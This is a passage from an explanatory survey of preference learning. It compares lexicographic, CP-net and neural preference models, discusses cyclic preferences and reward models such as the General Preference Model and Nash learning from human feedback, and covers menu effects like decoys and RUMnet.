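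CP-nets are harder to compare because they usually leave some pairs undecided. No CP-net can produce our first diner's complete order. Dinners 110 and 101 are neighbours in her ranking but differ in two attributes, so a chain of single-attribute changes between them would have to pass through a dinner ranked between them, and there is none. Coste-Marquis and colleagues consider a broader language in which one "all else being equal" statement can change several attributes at once. We could then add that, among dinners with meat, a spicy takeaway beats a mild home-cooked meal. Unlike CP-nets, this language can express every transitive relation, complete or not. Penalties, best-out, leximin and scalar scorers with enough hidden units can each express every preference order and nothing else.

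Two formalisms that express the same orders may need descriptions of very different lengths. For example, ten goals with penalties of 512, 256 and so on down to 1 rank all 1,024 dinners with ten yes-or-no attributes, without ties. Under best-out, each goal adds at most one level to the ranking, so the same order takes at least 1,023 goals. Coste-Marquis and colleagues found that none of the logical languages they studied is always the most compact, because each needs enormously long descriptions for some preferences that another can describe briefly.

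### Why a narrow formalism learns faster

Suppose a learner receives the diner's answers on random pairs and picks any order in its class that agrees with all of them. An order that is wrong on more than 10% of pairs has less than a 90% chance of agreeing with each answer, so its chance of agreeing with all m answers is below 0.9^m. If the class contains H orders, the chance that at least one such order agrees with all m answers is below H × 0.9^m.

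With ten yes/no attributes, there are about 3.7 billion fixed lexicographic orders, and 238 answers bring this chance below 5%. There are about 2^1,770 conditional trees, so the same guarantee takes about 11,700 answers. Both figures assume the diner's order is in the class.

A learner that can choose its questions needs far fewer. By the formulas of Booth and colleagues, it needs about 32 questions to identify exactly a fixed lexicographic order on ten attributes. It uses ten to find the better value of each attribute and 22 to sort the attributes by importance. Learning a conditional tree takes about 1,770 questions, and learning an arbitrary order takes at least 8,769, by the earlier counting argument.

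The number of orders a class can represent is a crude measure of how hard the class is to learn, because many of the orders may be nearly alike. Learning theorists often use the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* instead. For preferences, it is the size of the largest set of pairs on which the class can match every possible combination of answers. The number of random examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

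| Model | Strict orders of the eight dinners | VC dimension with 3 attributes | VC dimension with 10 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lexicographic order | 48 | 3 | 10 |
| One weight per attribute | 96 | 3 | 10 |
| Weights for attributes and pairs | 24,192 | 6 | 55 |
| Conditional lexicographic tree | 1,536 | 7 | 1,023 |
| Any strict order | 40,320 | 7 | 1,023 |

Conditional trees can express far fewer orders than weights for attributes and pairs of attributes can, but they have a higher VC dimension. Each of a tree's seven nodes has its own preference, so we can choose seven pairs of dinners, one for each node to decide, and set the nodes' preferences to match any combination of answers.

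Booth and colleagues show that no class of transitive relations can do better than this. If dots stand for the eight dinners and lines join eight pairs of them, the lines always contain a closed loop. If the diner's answers all point the same way around the loop, they form a cycle, which no transitive model can match. The limit therefore applies to every scalar network, however many weights it has. A pairwise model can predict cycles, so its VC dimension on the eight dinners can be as high as 28, the number of pairs.

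Conditional trees may be learnable in practice despite a VC dimension of 1,023, since Booth and colleagues point out that decision trees have a similar dimension and work well. The learning guarantee has to cover the hardest preferences in the class, and most people's preferences are probably simpler. Booth and colleagues build a tree from the top down, looking at each node for an attribute that fits the examples still undecided. The basic procedure stops if no attribute fits, so a single careless answer can make it fail. Training a network by gradient descent can continue after a contradictory answer, which only adds to the loss.

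The narrow formalism can lose its advantage when the diner doesn't fit it. Our diner picks the spicy dinner over the mild one when both have meat, and the mild one when neither does. Each dinner can be home-cooked or a takeaway, so there are four spicy-mild pairs with meat and four corresponding pairs without. A fixed lexicographic order or a three-weight scorer must treat corresponding pairs alike, so it gets at least four of the 28 possible pairs of dinners wrong. Its accuracy can't exceed 86% however much data it has, though with very few answers it may still predict better than a conditional tree or a large network. A test on only one kind of agent can therefore favour whichever formalism suits that agent, which is why Huelsman and Truszczynski needed a broad range of preference orders.

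Some methods compromise between narrow and flexible models. *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* combines the votes of many lexicographic models that fit the data, which worked better than earlier methods that use only one. *Voting-based ensemble learning for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains* (2019) reports that forests of small lexicographic trees predict better than single trees, and that the choice of voting rule makes little difference. *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement* starts from a network and builds in soft assumptions, such as that more of an attribute is always better or always worse. Training can override these assumptions for a user who doesn't fit them.

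To deal with scarce data, Gilbert and colleagues predict a preference only if all the simplest models that explain the data imply it. Suppose we know only that the diner chose 011 over 110, and we count an explanation as simplest if it uses a single number, assigned to one attribute. Then either she dislikes meat or she likes home cooking. Both explanations imply that she prefers 001 to 100, so the method predicts this. They give opposite rankings of 101 and 000, so it makes no prediction for that pair. An ordinary scalar scorer would almost always rank one above the other.

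### Getting readable rules out of a network

A person can read a lexicographic tree or a short list of ranked formulas and correct a wrong entry. The weights of a trained network are much harder to interpret. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, tried to recover readable rules from networks trained on recipe preferences. They asked 54 people to sort 21 recipes each, in three overlapping batches of ten, which gave 210 pairs per person. They labelled about 17% of pairs "uncertain" because the batches didn't settle which recipe the person preferred.

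Each person had a separate pairwise model, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Given two recipes, it chose the first, the second, or "uncertain". On pairs held out from training, the networks were right 83% of the time on average.

The researchers extracted rules from each network's answers, without using its weights. They sampled pairs of recipes, recorded which one the network preferred, and gave these answers to ILASP, a program that searches for a short list of logical rules that fits as many answers as possible. Each rule is a logical formula that adds to or subtracts from a recipe's cost at some priority level. The recipe with the lower cost at the most important level is preferred, and the other levels only break ties. In one sample list, vegetables, meat and difficulty lower the cost, while stewing raises it, as do dairy products in first courses.

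Fossemò and colleagues measured *fidelity*, the share of new pairs on which the rules and the network agree, for the ten people whose networks were most accurate. With 105 sampled pairs and at most five rules, fidelity averaged 72%, and each search took about 1.7 hours. Dropping the less informative recipe features beforehand raised fidelity to 74% and cut the time to 16 minutes. With 190 pairs and all features, fidelity fell to 65% and the search took six hours. The researchers suspect that this larger random sample happened to resemble the networks' training data less. Even at 74% fidelity, the rules disagreed with the network on about a quarter of the pairs, so they are at most a rough summary of what it does.

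Explaining one prediction at a time worked better. The researchers made small random changes to a pair of recipes, queried the network on the variants and extracted rules for those alone. Fidelity rose to 86%, with an average of 1.4 rules. Much smaller changes raised it above 96%, but the network can give the same output for more than 90% of such similar variants, so a rule that always predicted that output would score nearly as well. The averages also exclude the 5–10% of cases in which ILASP returned no rules.

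Rules could have high fidelity and still not describe the person. The participants had also rated ingredients and cooking methods from 1 to 10, so Fossemò and colleagues used these ratings to set the signs and priorities in a second version of each list. For the lists with 74% fidelity, the two versions agreed on only 61% of pairs.

ILASP can also learn directly from people's answers, without a network in between. Trained on 157 of each person's pairs and tested on the other 53, its best version was right 78% of the time, compared with the networks' 83%. The true gap may be larger or smaller, because the rules were tested only on the ten people whose preferences the networks predicted best, while the networks' average covers everyone, and because ILASP worked with coarser ingredient categories. The rules' precision was only 49%, compared with 83% for the networks, perhaps because the rules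 rarely identified the uncertain pairs correctly. Learning rules directly avoids the errors of approximating a network, but ILASP's best version took about 43 hours per person. A faster version that first compressed the recipe features took less than a minute and was right about 72% of the time.

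## Can a network represent preferences that form cycles?

A scalar scorer can't represent a cycle, however large the network is, but a pairwise model can. So can a network that gives each option a *vector*, a short list of numbers, and compares vectors by a rule that permits cycles. It is less clear how much the ability to represent cycles helps in practice. Models that have it have beaten scalar scorers on some tests that contain no cycles, and psychologists disagree about whether individual people have cyclic preferences.

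### Three dinners in a loop

Suppose our diner is choosing among a curry, a salmon fillet and a soup. The curry is the tastiest and the least healthy, the salmon is the healthiest and the most expensive, and the soup is the cheapest and the least tasty. She compares two dinners at a time on taste, price and health, and picks the one that wins on at least two. The curry then beats the salmon on taste and price, the salmon beats the soup on taste and health, and the soup beats the curry on price and health. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) turns this rule into a model of choice by adding random noise to each attribute, and shows that three attributes are enough to match any choice probabilities among three options.

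A model that gives each dish a single score would have to score the curry above the salmon, the salmon above the soup and the soup above the curry, so the curry's score would be higher than itself. Any strict ranking therefore gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. Of the six possible rankings, three get two pairs right (for example, curry, salmon, soup) and the other three get only one.

If the data contain each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry scorer reaches its lowest loss by giving all three dinners the same score, which means predicting 50% for every pair, rather than by picking one of the better rankings. The gaps curry − salmon, salmon − soup and soup − curry always add up to zero, so the scorer can make one choice more probable only by making another less probable. A confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than an equally confident right one lowers it.

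Training gradually shrinks the gaps between the scores towards zero. For example, the curry might start at 2, the salmon at 1 and the soup at 0, with a step size of 0.5 as before. These scores imply only a 12% chance that the soup beats the curry, so that comparison causes the largest correction. After one step on all three comparisons, the curry has dropped to 1.69, the soup has risen to 0.31 and the salmon has stayed at 1.

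### Reading two options together

A pairwise model has a separate output for each pair, so its three predictions need not fit one ranking. Munos, Valko and colleagues point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a model is also less sensitive to how often each pair appears in the data. Suppose each dinner beats the next one in the cycle 70% of the time, but the data contain ten times as many records for each of curry against salmon and salmon against soup as for soup against curry. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores give 65% for each of the two common comparisons and 22% for the rare one. A pairwise model with enough records of each pair would learn 70% for all three.

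The drawbacks are inconsistency and extra computation. To compare two chatbot responses, developers typically put the prompt and both responses into one text and train a language model to output which is better. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, note that language models don't treat the two positions alike, partly because they process each word using only the words before it, so the verdict can depend on which response comes first. Shuffling the order during training reduces the problem, but they report that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Running the model in both orders, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński suggest, solves the problem but doubles the computation.

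Comparing every pair of options takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of options. For 100 responses, a pairwise model needs 4,950 runs, or 9,900 if it sees each pair in both orders, while a scalar scorer needs 100. A fully flexible pairwise model also needs more data, because the answers to some pairs may not help it predict the others.

### The General Preference Model

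Zhang and colleagues' *General Preference Model* reads one option at a time, like a scalar scorer, but outputs a vector. In the simplest version, each option has two coordinates, x and y, and the score of A over B is

s(A, B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B.

The logistic function turns this score into the probability that A wins. Swapping the options reverses the sign of the score, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the order of the options has no effect. In matrix notation, the score is the product of A's vector, a fixed matrix and B's vector. The matrix is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping its rows and columns changes the sign of every entry.

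If all vectors have length 1, they lie on a circle, and the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. Each option beats the options less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind.

For rock-paper-scissors, we can put rock at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240. Their coordinates are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The score of rock over scissors is

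1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866,

and scissors over paper and paper over rock get the same score. The logistic function turns 0.866 into a probability of 0.70. In the real game the winner always wins, so the scores have to be larger. Zhang and colleagues divide them by 0.1 in their training loss, which gives 8.66 and a probability of 99.98%.

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which every option has y = 1, so the formula reduces to x_A − x_B, the difference between two ordinary scores. The version that Zhang and colleagues train on chatbot responses rescales vectors to length 1, so it can only approximate this case. It can do so by keeping the options close together on the circle and multiplying the score by a large number.

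To represent more complicated preferences, the model uses several pairs of coordinates. Each pair contributes a score, and the total is a weighted sum of these scores. The network computes the weights from the prompt, so it could, for instance, give one pair more weight for factual questions and another more weight for creative writing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k coordinates per option are enough to reproduce any table of preference probabilities among k options, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. The proof uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of winning to the probability of losing. The first k coordinates of an option A identify it, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. The other k hold half the log-odds of each option beating A. To get the log-odds of A beating another option B, the formula takes half from B's vector and half from A's.

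A second theorem shows that half as many coordinates are enough when the number of options is even, so each of the eight dinners needs at most eight coordinates instead of 16. That is still 64 coordinates in all to represent 28 probabilities. The number of possible chatbot responses is practically unlimited, and Zhang and colleagues used between two and eight coordinates for each response. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the models they trained can express every preference over responses.

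This approach still saves computation. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 runs of the network, followed by 4,950 multiplications of short vectors, which take almost no computation.

Earlier models used similar formulas. Chen and Joachims's 2016 Blade-Chest model gives each player in a game one vector for attack and another for defence. A player's score combines its attack with the opponent's defence and subtracts the reverse, so the comparison is also skew-symmetric. In *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2017), Duan, Li and colleagues learn the matrix as well as the vectors, and show that one version of Blade-Chest is a special case of their model. Both models learn separate vectors for each player or item in the data. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the vectors with a language model, so they can also compare responses that nobody has judged.

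### What the tests show

To test their model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated chatbot responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each, and they trained two-billion-parameter models on them. Their General Preference Model got 100% of the test comparisons right on all four datasets, while Bradley-Terry scorers got 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

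Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results with random guessing, but no scalar scorer could exceed 67% on complete three-way cycles, and three of the four results are close to that limit. The test pairs came from the same collection of cycles as the training pairs, so a flexible model could do well by learning that the third comparison always closes the loop, a poor rule for ordinary data. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that people's preferences are cyclic, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria and no person judged the three pairs.

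On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the General Preference Model with two billion parameters raised the average score by 7.44 points over Bradley-Terry, from 74.85% to 82.29%. With eight billion parameters, the gain was only 1.34 points, from 90.56% to 91.90%. These figures use the best of four vector sizes at each scale, though every size had a higher average score than Bradley-Terry. At the larger scale, Bradley-Terry was still slightly ahead on reasoning.

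Each RewardBench item has a prompt with one better and one worse response, so the correct answers don't form cycles and a scalar scorer could in principle get them all right. The improvement must therefore come from how well the models learned. Perhaps several coordinates make it easier to learn different aspects of quality, or the new output layer trains better.

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of preference model to train a chatbot. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, generated several responses to each prompt. The preference model compared them, and training made the winning responses more probable. They did this three times with each of two methods. SPPO, an existing method, uses the estimated probability that a response wins, while their own method, GPO, uses the log-odds. GPT-4-turbo then judged the trained chatbots' answers against its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark,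 which reports a raw win rate and one corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Method and size of preference model | Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 42.1% | 40.0% | 2,136 |
| SPPO, 2 billion | General Preference | 45.6% | 36.1% | 2,498 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 40.9% | 42.6% | 1,948 |
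| SPPO, 8 billion | General Preference | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2,385 |
| GPO, 2 billion | Bradley-Terry | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| GPO, 2 billion | General Preference | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| GPO, 8 billion | Bradley-Terry | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| GPO, 8 billion | General Preference | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The table gives the results after the third round. Over all three rounds, the General Preference Model had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the lower length-controlled rate in 10. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may score comprehensive answers higher. But the length-controlled rates give little reason to think the answers were better once length is accounted for. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted GPO to account for length, the two models' length-controlled rates were nearly equal, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

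### A guarantee that cyclic models lose

The *log-likelihood*, which is the total loss with the sign reversed, measures how well a model fits a set of records. If it is a *concave* function of the parameters, it has no separate lower peaks where a method that keeps climbing in small enough steps could get stuck. The Bradley-Terry model with one free score per option has a concave log-likelihood. Makhijani and Ugander proved that no model that allows cycles can have one.

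Suppose the model gives each option a vector of parameters and has a rule f(a, b) for the probability that an option with vector a beats one with vector b. Since f(a, b) and f(b, a) add up to 1, two options with the same vector each win half the time. Now suppose that the logarithm of f is concave and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability above 1/2. Concavity means that f at the average of several inputs is at least the geometric mean of its values at those inputs. If we average (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), both positions contain the same vector m = (A + B + C)/3. So f(m, m) would have to be above 1/2, but it is exactly 1/2. (Makhijani and Ugander's own proof averages two pairs at a time and takes a few more steps.)

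Their abstract states the result for any parametric model, but the proof applies only if the parameters belong to individual options. A model with a separate parameter for every pair can have a concave log-likelihood and express cycles, though it can't predict pairs it hasn't seen. Another exception is a model that keeps the options' vectors fixed and trains only the weights on their scores. For example, we can fix the rock, scissors and paper vectors above and learn a single number that multiplies the score. The log-likelihood is concave in that number, and any positive value gives a cycle.

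The theorem has limited importance for neural networks because training a hidden layer generally destroys concavity, even in a scalar scorer. Developers who use deep networks have therefore already given up the guarantee of finding the best scores. The theorem matters more to a statistician with a small dataset who could otherwise fit a Bradley-Terry model and keep that guarantee.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

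Most preferences that contain cycles also contain a substantial amount of ranking. Suppose our diner now picks the curry over the salmon 60% of the time, the salmon over the soup 60% of the time, and the soup over the curry 90% of the time. To separate the ranking from the cycle, we give each dinner a utility equal to its average log-odds against all three dinners, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. The curry gets −0.60, the salmon 0 and the soup 0.60. The differences between these utilities are the ranking part of the log-odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

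| Comparison | Probability | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry over salmon | 60% | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| Salmon over soup | 60% | 0.41 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| Soup over curry | 90% | 2.20 | 1.19 | 1.00 |

Apart from rounding, the two parts add up to the log-odds. The cyclic part is the same all the way round, like a current in a loop. With more options, it can be a mixture of many loops, but each option's cyclic scores still average out to zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use a general version of this split, which Balduzzi and colleagues had proved in 2019, and build it into a network. Their *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic* model adds an ordinary scalar score to the General Preference Model's vectors:

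s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score of A over B.

The scalar score lets the hybrid model represent a cycle together with an option that beats everything in it, which short vectors can't always do. Suppose the curry, the salmon and the soup form a cycle, and a fourth dinner beats all three. With two coordinates, a dinner beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so the three would have to lie within the half circle ahead of the fourth. But within a half circle, each dinner beats any that are ahead of it, so the three would form a ranking instead of a cycle. Huang and colleagues show that more coordinates help, but that for any fixed number, some cycles still can't be represented together with an overall winner. The hybrid model can represent both by giving the winner a high enough scalar score. This limit on vectors doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which lets the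 number of coordinates grow with the number of options.

Huang and colleagues tested this on sets of four responses, with three in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, the level expected from always picking the fourth response and choosing at random within the cycle. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy than a General Preference Model with four coordinates, while one with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

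On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model usually has to find the best of four responses, the differences were small:

| Size | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| 8 billion parameters | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The General Preference Model thus lost almost all of its advantage over Bradley-Terry at the smaller size and all of it at the larger one. The hybrid's 0.85-point lead at the larger size is also hard to interpret. When Huang and colleagues removed the rule that vectors must have length 1, one version rose from 70.67% to 71.25%, above every complete model they tested, while another fell by almost a point.

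The scalar and cyclic parts of the trained model aren't cleanly separated either. In theory, the vectors should average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore have learned some of the ranking, so a developer could be wrong to treat the scalar part as the preference with the cycles removed.

### Are individual people cyclic?

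Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) provides the classic evidence that people's preferences can form cycles. Tversky offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Some students tended to choose the bigger prize when the chances of winning were close, but the better chance when they were far apart. Together these habits produce a cycle. Tversky had screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to behave this way, so his experiment shows that such cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

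Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a consistent cycle in a person's majority choices may not reveal a cyclic preference. She might have a transitive ranking at every moment but change it from one occasion to the next. Suppose she is equally likely to rank three dinners curry, salmon, soup; or salmon, soup, curry; or soup, curry, salmon. Then she picks curry over salmon two-thirds of the time, salmon over soup two-thirds of the time, and soup over curry two-thirds of the time, so her majority choices form a cycle.

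Independent random utilities can also produce majority cycles if their spreads differ. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has six 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3, even though every roll of all four dice produces an ordinary ranking. These cycles can't occur if the random part of every option's utility has the same distribution, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

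Changing rankings can explain cyclic choices only up to a limit. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 200%. If each choice is made 60% of the time, the total is 180%, which changing rankings can explain. The 60%, 60% and 90% in the example above add up to 210%, which is over the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to re-examine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with transitive preferences.

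Some people may well have cyclic preferences, especially when they compare options on several attributes, but the evidence that this is common is weak. The choice data used to train networks can rarely settle the question, because that would require many repeated answers from the same person on the same pairs.

Group data contain more cycles, and pooling people with different rankings can create them. Duan and colleagues counted three-way cycles in seven datasets. They reported 26.87% of possible cycles in a dataset with 100 kinds of sushi and none in one with ten kinds. The 26.87% figure is suspicious because, if every pair has one winner, at most 25.8% of the triples among 100 items can be cyclic, and coin flips would give 25% on average. They must therefore have treated ties or missing pairs in some other way. The 100-item dataset also had only about five records per pair, compared with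 about 2,200 in the ten-item one, so many of its cycles could be noise.

Allowing for cycles hardly improved predictions in these data. In the five datasets for which Duan and colleagues report accuracy, their model beat Bradley-Terry by 0.02 to 0.26 percentage points, less than the variation between test splits. They argue that accuracy can understate the importance of cycles. In a made-up example, a transitive model gets two of eight match-ups wrong, but these match-ups have few records, so its accuracy is only 2.1 points lower. The errors matter if someone has to make a high-stakes decision about one of those match-ups.

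### What is the best option in a cycle?

If a diner prefers curry to salmon, salmon to soup and soup to curry, then whichever dish a meal planner serves, the diner would rather have had another. Munos and colleagues propose looking for the best *policy*, a rule for choosing a dish, possibly at random. In a game where two planners each pick a policy and a diner chooses between the resulting dinners, a policy is a *Nash equilibrium* strategy if no rival policy can beat it more than half the time. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists when the number of options is finite.

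For three options in a cycle, the solution gives each option a probability proportional to how far the contest between the other two is from 50%. With the earlier probabilities of 60%, 60% and 90%, the distances are 10 points for curry against salmon, 10 for salmon against soup and 40 for soup against curry. The planner should therefore serve salmon two-thirds of the time, and curry and soup one-sixth of the time each. Against this mixture, each dinner wins exactly half the time.

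The soup has the highest utility in the ranking part of the same preferences, and a Bradley-Terry scorer fitted to equal numbers of comparisons also puts it first. It is the best choice if we don't know what the alternative will be, because it wins 65% of the time against a random choice of the other two dinners, compared with 50% for the salmon. But a rival who knows that the planner always serves soup can offer salmon and win 60% of the time. The Nash policy protects against such a rival, but it sometimes serves the curry, which does worst on average.

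Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy also reflects the diversity of a population better. In their example, three types of people, in almost equal numbers, have different preferences, and their average preferences over three responses form a cycle. A reward model gives one response a slightly higher score, so a chatbot trained only to maximise the score would always produce it. A tiny change in the population can make the chatbot switch to another response. The Nash policy uses all three responses about equally and changes only slightly when the population does. The case for a mixture is less obvious for one person, who may not want the result to depend on chance.

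The two goals can conflict even without cycles. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and a planner must choose between two policies. One always serves a dinner with a score of 1. The other serves a dinner with a score of 6 30% of the time and one with a score of 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 1.8, but the diner prefers its dinner only 49% of the time. Munos and colleagues point out that, in general, maximising the score need not maximise the probability of winning. Their method, Nash-MD, trains a language model to beat a blend of its current and starting versions. In a simplified setting, they prove that it converges to an equilibrium that includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

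Zhang and colleagues' GPO maximises log-odds instead of the probability of winning, so a choice that people make 99% of the time counts for much more than one they make 90% of the time. In the dinner example, the planner would serve the salmon about 73% of the time instead of 67%.

Two papers from May 2026 change how the chatbot learns from such preferences. Besides the hybrid model, Huang and colleagues propose a schedule that starts with the ranking part and gradually adds the cyclic part. With a two-billion-parameter preference model, the schedule raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.00% to 44.75%. With an eight-billion-parameter preference model, it did worse than fixed weights on another benchmark in the second round of training.

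*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of long answers. It uses the General Preference Model with three pairs of coordinates and initially keeps their three scores separate. For each prompt, the chatbot writes eight responses, and the method measures how well each one does against the others on each score. It then rescales the three sets of results to have the same spread before adding them, so that no score dominates just because its numbers are larger. If the differences between responses start to become concentrated in one score, a monitor reduces that score's weight.

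The resulting chatbot reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with answers averaging 1,600 tokens. A chatbot trained similarly with a Bradley-Terry reward model reached 41.92%, with answers averaging 1,893 tokens. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because both figures are from the third pass through the training prompts and the Bradley-Terry version had peaked earlier. The study also used only one starting model and one set of preference data, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.

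The gain probably has little to do with cycles. With only one pair of coordinates, which is enough to represent rock-paper-scissors, the win rate was 44.21%. Rescaling all the scores together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points and made answers longer again, at 2,104 tokens. Turning off the monitor reduced the win rate by 3.67 points at the third pass and 8.65 at the fifth. These results suggest that the vectors helped mainly by giving the training method several measures of quality to balance.

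## How well do networks predict people's actual choices, including choices that depend on the menu?

Networks usually predict choices better than the standard formulas of economics and psychology once they have thousands of records to learn from. In the tests below, their advantage ranges from less than one percentage point to 17. The largest advantages come mostly from letting attributes interact. Letting predictions depend on the other options on the menu clearly improved them for flight bookings and gambles, but only slightly for hotels and news. The advantage can also disappear with a different group of people. One network was clearly better than a psychological model at predicting choices made in a laboratory, but slightly worse than that model at predicting choices made online.

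### Why pairwise probabilities don't fit one scale

The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds along a chain of comparisons. If a diner chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the model predicts that she will choose A over C 84.5% of the time, but her actual rate may differ.

The Bradley-Terry model can fail badly when some options are easier to compare than others. Suppose a diner picks curry over salmon half the time. She also picks curry with a free dessert over the same curry without one 99% of the time, because the comparison is so easy. The model must then predict that she picks the curry with dessert over the salmon 99% of the time. But a dessert will hardly sway her on an evening when she wants fish. The model uses the gap between two scores to represent both how much better one option is and how easy the two are to compare. Unlike a pairwise model, a larger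 scalar scorer has the same problem, since it still turns a single gap into a probability.

### Irrelevant alternatives and decoys

For menus with more than two options, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry is the *multinomial logit* model:

P(A chosen from the menu) = e^(s(A)) / (sum of e^(s(X)) over every option X on the menu).

Dividing A's probability by B's cancels the sum and leaves e^(s(A) − s(B)), so the ratio is the same on every menu that contains both options. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on it in 1959. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, stress that adding layers to the scorer can't remove IIA, because it comes from the formula, not the scores.

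Near-duplicates are enough to break IIA. Suppose a street has one curry house and one fish restaurant, and each gets half the customers. A second, identical curry house then opens. IIA requires all three to get equal shares, so the fish restaurant would drop to a third. More plausibly, it keeps its half and the curry houses split the rest equally. Transport researchers call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which half the buses are painted another colour, which shouldn't change how many people drive.

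*Decoys* are harder to explain. Suppose people choose between cheap noodles and a better but more expensive steak, and 60% take the noodles. We then add a hotel steak that is slightly less tasty than the first steak and much more expensive. Hardly anyone wants it, but it makes the first steak look like a good deal, and the first steak's share might rise from 40% to 53%. Under IIA, the shares of the noodles and the first steak must stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, so the first steak's share can't exceed 40%.

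Marketing researchers call this the *attraction effect*. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) describes it along with two other effects. In the *compromise effect*, an option becomes more popular when adding a more extreme one makes it the middle choice. In the *similarity effect*, two similar options split their supporters, as the curry houses do.

These effects can all change which option is most popular, but not all of them mean that anyone's preferences have changed. If 55% of people want curry and 45% want fish, a second curry house splits the curry customers and makes the fish restaurant the most popular of the three, though nobody has changed their mind. In the decoy example, however, the steak gains customers, so if the same people choose both times and know what they want, some of them have switched from noodles to steak because of an option they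 didn't take.

### Random utility models and RUMnet

A *random utility model* assumes that each choice maximises a utility function drawn at random from a distribution. The randomness can represent differences between people, changes in one person's mood, or attributes missing from the data. Multinomial logit is the special case in which each option's utility is a fixed score plus independent noise from the same Gumbel distribution.

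With other distributions, a random utility model is much less restrictive. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A can beat C anywhere from 40% to 100% of the time. The figure is 40% if the diner ranks the options A, B, C 40% of the time, B, C, A 30% of the time and C, A, B the remaining 30%. It is 100% if she always ranks A above C and only the position of B varies.

Aouad and Désir turn the idea into a network called RUMnet in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks*. One part of RUMnet computes an option's utility from the known attributes of the option and the customer, along with numbers that represent factors missing from the data. Other small networks produce K versions of these numbers for the option and K for the customer. RUMnet computes multinomial logit probabilities for each of the K² combinations and averages them.

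Averaging helps because choices that satisfy IIA within each of a person's moods can violate it when averaged across moods. Suppose our diner scores every curry at 4 and salmon at 0 in a curry mood, reverses those scores in a fish mood, and is in each mood half the time. From a menu of one curry and one salmon, she takes the salmon 50% of the time. With two identical curries on the menu, the probability that she takes the salmon is 0.9% in the curry mood and 96.5% in the fish mood, which averages to 48.7%.

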